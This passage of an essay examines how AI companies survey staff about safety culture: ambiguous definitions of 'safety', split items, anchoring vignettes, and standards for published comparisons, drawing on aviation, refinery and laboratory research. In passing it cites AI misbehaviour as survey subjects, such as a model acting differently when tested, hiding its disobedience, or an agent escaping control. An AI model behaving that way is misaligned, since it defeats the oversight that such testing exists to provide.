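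Survey designers also tend to define the wrong words. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies should do. The survey began by defining "AGI", "AGI labs" and "AGI safety and governance practices". It defined these practices as internal policies, processes and structures "intended to reduce risk", without specifying which risk. It didn't define "safety" alone, although several statements used the word. Nobody disagreed that a significant fraction of employees should work on "model safety and alignment" rather than capabilities, but an expert thinking of hallucinations could have agreed as readily as one thinking of a system that escapes control.

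On average, 85.2% of the experts agreed that companies should adopt a given practice. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and call this "a feature, not a bug" because they were looking for ideas with broad support. That is fair for their purpose, but a safety culture survey needs items on which a badly run company would score badly. Schuett and colleagues also think that some respondents may have read "should" as "should now" and others as "should as AGI approaches".

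Examples may not help respondents who don't recognize them. When the researchers asked whether companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, 25.5% of respondents chose "I don't know", although the statement named two such frameworks. The researchers suspect that many respondents had heard of neither, and wish they had described the idea more plainly. A definition of misalignment that relies on terms such as "scheming" or "scalable oversight" would probably fail in the same way with a sales team.

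The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) survey has a similar gap. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes the full questionnaire, whose opening page defines "Organization", "Leaders" and "Individuals" but not "safety". One item, "Leaders place safety before production", is close to Item A. Most FAA staff presumably think of passengers when they read it. Another item asks whether "our work facilities are conducive to the safe performance of our duties", which could easily make an inspector think of her own safety.

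A definition can also hint at the desired answer. Employees who read on the first page that safety means preventing catastrophe may feel uncomfortable disagreeing with Item C ("Leadership treats safety as a priority"), and content moderators may conclude that the company doesn't count their work as safety. To test whether a definition helps, designers can show it to a random half of the staff and give everyone the same written probe. If 40% of the people without the definition have the intended reading and 45% of those with it do, the definition has made little difference.

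### One item for each danger

The best-known precedent for splitting comes from oil refining. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in March 2005. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then examined BP's five US refineries and reported in January 2007. It distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other events that mostly hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP's personal injury rates had been improving, and the company had wrongly taken this as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

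The Baker panel used this distinction in its staff survey. Many of the items asked about "process safety" instead of "safety", including one on whether process safety concerns came second to production goals in the respondent's work group. The term alone could make the distinction because American regulators had used it since 1992, and most refinery workers had probably met it in training. AI companies have no equally settled term. Many of the experts in Field's survey barely knew the vocabulary of safety research, so an item for all staff has to describe the danger explicitly, as part (d) does.

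There is some evidence that splitting a question works better than explaining its terms. In *Clarifying Categorical Concepts in a Web Survey* (2013), Cleo Redline found that instructions worked when they came before the answer options, but that turning them into a series of questions worked better. Her questions were about facts, but the same probably holds for questions about attitudes, since respondents can skip an instruction more easily than a question they have to answer.

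The new problem is that many people know nothing about part (d). Suppose a company has 200 staff, including 40 researchers who know the record and average 2.8 on it. Of the other 160, 120 choose "don't know" and 40 guess "agree". The 80 scores then average 3.4. Without a "don't know" option, all 160 might guess "agree", which would raise the average to 3.76. The company should therefore offer the option, report how many people chose it, and give the researchers' average separately if the group is large enough to protect them. The 120 "don't know" answers also show how little most of the staff hear about such decisions.

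Splitting items also makes the survey longer. If half the items in a forty-item survey use the word "safety", splitting them all brings the total to a hundred. Worthington and colleagues handled a similar problem by giving each person a random 20 of their 75 items, and the median respondent finished in 7.6 minutes. But this left so many gaps in the data that they couldn't check statistically how the items related to one another, and they strongly recommend giving every respondent all the items in future. An AI company would do better to split only the items that it will use in a decision.

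Respondents who see the four parts together may also guess that management cares most about (d), the gravest. Showing the parts in random order on separate pages makes this less likely. Averaging the four answers would give each danger the same weight everywhere, so differences in how respondents read "safety" could no longer create a gap like the one between the two invented companies with the same culture. But an average could also hide careless tests behind good filters, as BP's falling injury rates hid its neglected equipment.

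### Naming what happened

Gao and colleagues dropped the term "AI safety" from their questionnaire and asked about specific failures. The event version of Item A takes the same approach, and it would capture the complaint of the invented alignment researcher whose colleagues were using a model before anyone knew why it behaved differently in tests. Because the event either happened or didn't, an auditor could also check the answer against the company's records.

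The rewritten item no longer measures quite the same thing, though. A company could put a model into use too early because nobody read the testers' report, even if there was no deadline. Thirty "yes" answers may describe thirty events or one. Answering "yes" is also close to making an admission, so some employees will be nervous about doing it, and some lawyers won't want the question asked. The item also misses any kind of event that nobody thought of when writing it.

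The best evidence on concrete wording comes from university laboratories. In *Safety Climate Measurement*, Keiser and Payne (2018) surveyed 746 people in five kinds of lab. Safety climate is what staff perceive of safety policies and practices at a given time, and the term is often used interchangeably with safety culture in surveys. Everyone answered nine general items, such as "Equipment in my lab is checked to make sure it is free of faults", and the same nine with examples from their own kind of lab. The examples for animal researchers included incinerators and cage washers, while those for people in computer labs included extension cords, stepladders and microwaves.

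Both the general items and the items with examples failed the test of scalar invariance across the five kinds of lab, so adding examples didn't make the labs comparable. This is not very surprising, since each lab saw a different list.

The examples helped only in the group that worked with computers or human volunteers. There, the detailed items correlated more strongly with safety knowledge (0.62 against 0.43) and with fewer injuries (−0.34 against −0.13), and the computer labs accounted for most of the difference. In the other four groups the examples made no significant difference, except that among biologists the detailed items were slightly worse at predicting whether people followed safety rules. Keiser and Payne suggest that people who handle chemicals already know what the dangers are, while people at desks aren't sure what counts as a danger.

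This explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask respondents how they had understood the items. If it is right, examples would help an AI company's recruiters and account managers most and its alignment researchers least. The two groups would then understand the items more similarly, but the company would still have to show this before comparing their answers.

### Scenarios that everyone rates

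Anchoring vignettes are short scenarios that all respondents rate on the same scale as their own situation. Gary King and colleagues set out the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). The researchers asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted a long-ruling party out of power. When the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the scenarios, the order reversed.

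For Item A, two invented employees might rate the three scenario companies and their own like this.

| | Support agent | Alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Company K (releases on time) | 2 | 1 |
| Company L (half the tests) | 4 | 2 |
| Company M (waits for a fix) | 5 | 4 |
| Own company | 4 | 2 |

The two employees' raw scores for their own company are two points apart, but both put it level with Company L, so the researcher is just a harsher marker. With three scenarios, an employee's own company can take seven positions (below K, level with K, between K and L, and so on up to above M), and the analyst compares those positions instead of the scores. If an employee gives K and L the same rating, the position is uncertain, and an employee who rates K above M has probably misread something.

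The method corrects for how people use the scale but does not by itself correct for what they think the question is about. The agent may have been thinking of hidden actions when she rated K, L and M, because the scenarios describe them, and of filters when she rated her own company. Her position would then be based on ratings of two different dangers. Putting the scenarios first should help, since they show what the question means. Daniel Hopkins and Gary King recommend that order for this reason in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (2010).

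A different kind of scenario can reveal how respondents understand "safety". Suppose Company N delays a launch for nine days to repair its filters and in the same week cuts short its tests for deception. Respondents who take "safety" to mean content moderation will rate N highly, while those who take it to mean preventing misalignment won't. But designers can't use N to correct scores, because the correction assumes that everyone sees the same level of the same thing in a scenario.

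It also assumes that people judge their own company by the standard they apply to invented ones. Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), using older English people's ratings of their memory and mobility. They rejected both, although a less demanding test did not reject the common standard for memory. A common standard looks especially doubtful at an AI company, since criticising one's employer may carry risks that criticising the invented Company K does not. Scenarios for Items A to C would also add about 200 words and nine ratings to the survey.

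### Picking a repair and keeping the trend

For a survey about misaligned systems, the best replacement for Item A is probably part (d) of the split item, with a "don't know" option and one event item as a check. Scenarios are worth the time when an auditor is comparing two companies and already has wording that staff at both understand the same way. Adding only a definition is the weakest of the four repairs and makes sense mainly when the company can't change the items.

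Worthington and colleagues advise against changing their items, because small changes in wording can have unpredictable effects on the answers. This is a good reason to keep an item that works, but it doesn't justify keeping one that staff misread. A company with several years of results can ask a random half of its staff the old Item A and the other half the new one. To detect a difference of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, it needs about 175 people in each half. The company can then use the difference to compare its new average with earlier ones. The same adjustment doesn't work for separate teams, because the new wording will change scores much more in a support team that took "safety" to mean filters than in a research team that already read the item as intended.

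### When the differences are the finding

Some people would object that if safety culture consists of shared attitudes, a workforce that can't agree on what "safety" means has a weak safety culture. On their view, a survey worded to avoid this disagreement hides the most important result.

They are right when the readings reflect what people pay attention to. At a company that builds autonomous agents, it would be worrying if only a tenth of the engineers who launch them ever thought about an agent escaping control. But they are wrong when the readings reflect vocabulary, for example, if a moderator uses "safety" to mean filters because her department is called Trust and Safety, but takes misaligned systems very seriously under another name.

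The sorting task can help tell these cases apart. If people who thought of filters at Item A also mark the case of a model hiding its disobedience as a safety issue, the difference is mostly habit. If they don't, the company has found a gap in its culture. Either way, the company should report the shares separately from the score.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, some air traffic service providers hold workshops after their safety culture surveys, where controllers, engineers or managers meet in separate groups to discuss the results. Some of these providers consider the workshops the most valuable part of the process, partly because they clear up misunderstandings. After its own survey, an AI company could show each team how its members understood "safety" and ask whether that is how they should understand it.

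### When a general item is enough

A second objection is that people have a general sense of whether their employer cuts corners, and that a vague item like Item A, which was never meant to be about one danger, is the right way to measure it.

There is evidence for this from other industries. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2019) combined 120 samples covering 81,213 people and compared general questionnaires with ones written for a particular industry. The industry-specific questionnaires better predicted how safely people behaved (a correlation of 0.53 against 0.47) and how risky they thought their work was (−0.51 against −0.38). The general ones better predicted errors and near misses (−0.32 against −0.09). The difference wasn't significant for accidents and injuries. Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern with an old principle from research on attitudes,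 that general attitudes best predict general outcomes and specific attitudes best predict specific ones.

The comparison is rough. A questionnaire counted as industry-specific if it gave any context at all, even just the words "health care", and only four of the samples link such questionnaires to perceived risk. More importantly, staff in construction, mining and trucking mostly agree that the core meaning of "safety" is that people don't get hurt at work. A general item can therefore leave out the details and still be about the same thing, which may not be true at an AI company.

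The split item can test whether the general one is good enough. If most people give the four parts the same or neighbouring answers, they have a general attitude that the original Item A captures well enough. If the same people give 4 to filters and 2 to misaligned systems, a general score hides the difference. If the test supports the general item, the company can report the result as staff's overall confidence that launches don't override safety, however they understand the word. That is worth tracking from year to year as a warning sign, but it would be wrong to cite it to a regulator as evidence about catastrophic risk.

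### A standard for published results

Published results of such surveys can have large effects. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) recounts how press coverage of an earlier FAA survey, together with employees' concerns about how the agency certified aircraft, led Congress to require a new survey every year. Before anyone relies on a comparison of safety cultures, they should check that the people who ran the survey met five conditions:

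1. They state the intended reading of "safety", in enough detail for a stranger to sort borderline events.
2. They interviewed staff from every team or company in the comparison about the items.
3. They report what share of each group had each reading, and how many people that figure rests on.
4. They retested each item on new people after changing its wording.
5. They compare only groups that understood the items alike, and only on the danger that the items cover.

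Someone ranking companies needs all five of these, but a manager following one team from year to year can do without most of them. The third matters most to outsiders who want to judge a gap. Good written probes in every group can partly replace missing interviews.

The FAA's survey, which Worthington and colleagues developed with some care, meets few of them. Four researchers began with over 700 items from existing questionnaires and kept about 300 that fitted a model of safety culture from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Specialists with doctorates rated how well each item measured its part of the model, which left 146. Staff representatives then rated whether their colleagues could "comprehend and answer" each item, which left 75. The researchers describe no interviews in which employees themselves explained an item. They also made minor changes to the wording and do not describe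 a retest.

The survey went to 7,734 employees, and 37.2% gave usable answers. Worthington and colleagues recommend comparing offices to find "cultural silos", but acknowledge that their design ruled out statistical validation. On some subjects more than 10% of the answers were "NA/Don't know", and they sensibly suggest interviews or group discussions to find out why. They used a five-point scale, but the one they print for other agencies to reuse has six options and no midpoint. These gaps probably matter less at an aviation regulator, where most people agree on the main danger, than they would at an AI company.

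We can apply the same conditions to an invented headline, "Company North's safety culture beats Company South's". The story says that 78% of 400 staff at North and 66% of 350 at South agreed with Item A, and links to a consultancy's report.

| Condition | What the invented consultancy did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | Defined safety as "developing AI responsibly" | No, since this doesn't settle whether a racist output or an escaped agent counts |
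| Interviews | Interviewed ten people, all at North | Half, since nobody at South explained an answer |
| Shares of readings | Asked no probes | No |
| Retest | Changed "rarely" to "never" after the interviews and went straight to the survey | No |
| Limits on comparison | Drew a conclusion about the whole culture from one item | No |

The 12-percentage-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 6 points, but different readings could explain all of it. For example, at both companies, 90% of the people who think of filters might agree with Item A, compared with 40% of those who think of misaligned systems. If the share who think of filters is 24 points higher at North and the share who think of misaligned systems is 24 points lower, agreement will be 12 points higher at North even if the companies have the same record (0.24 × 50 = 12).

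A careful reporter could still write that more staff at North than at South agree that safety is never sacrificed for a launch, and add that nobody asked them what they meant by safety. To say more, she would need the consultancy to give both workforces a written probe and compare people who had the same danger in mind. If agreement were still higher at North among those who thought of misaligned systems, and they did similar jobs at both companies, she could report that these employees at North trust their company's launches more than their counterparts at South do. This claim would be narrower, and it would still describe only what employees believe about the launches, which the testing records might not support.
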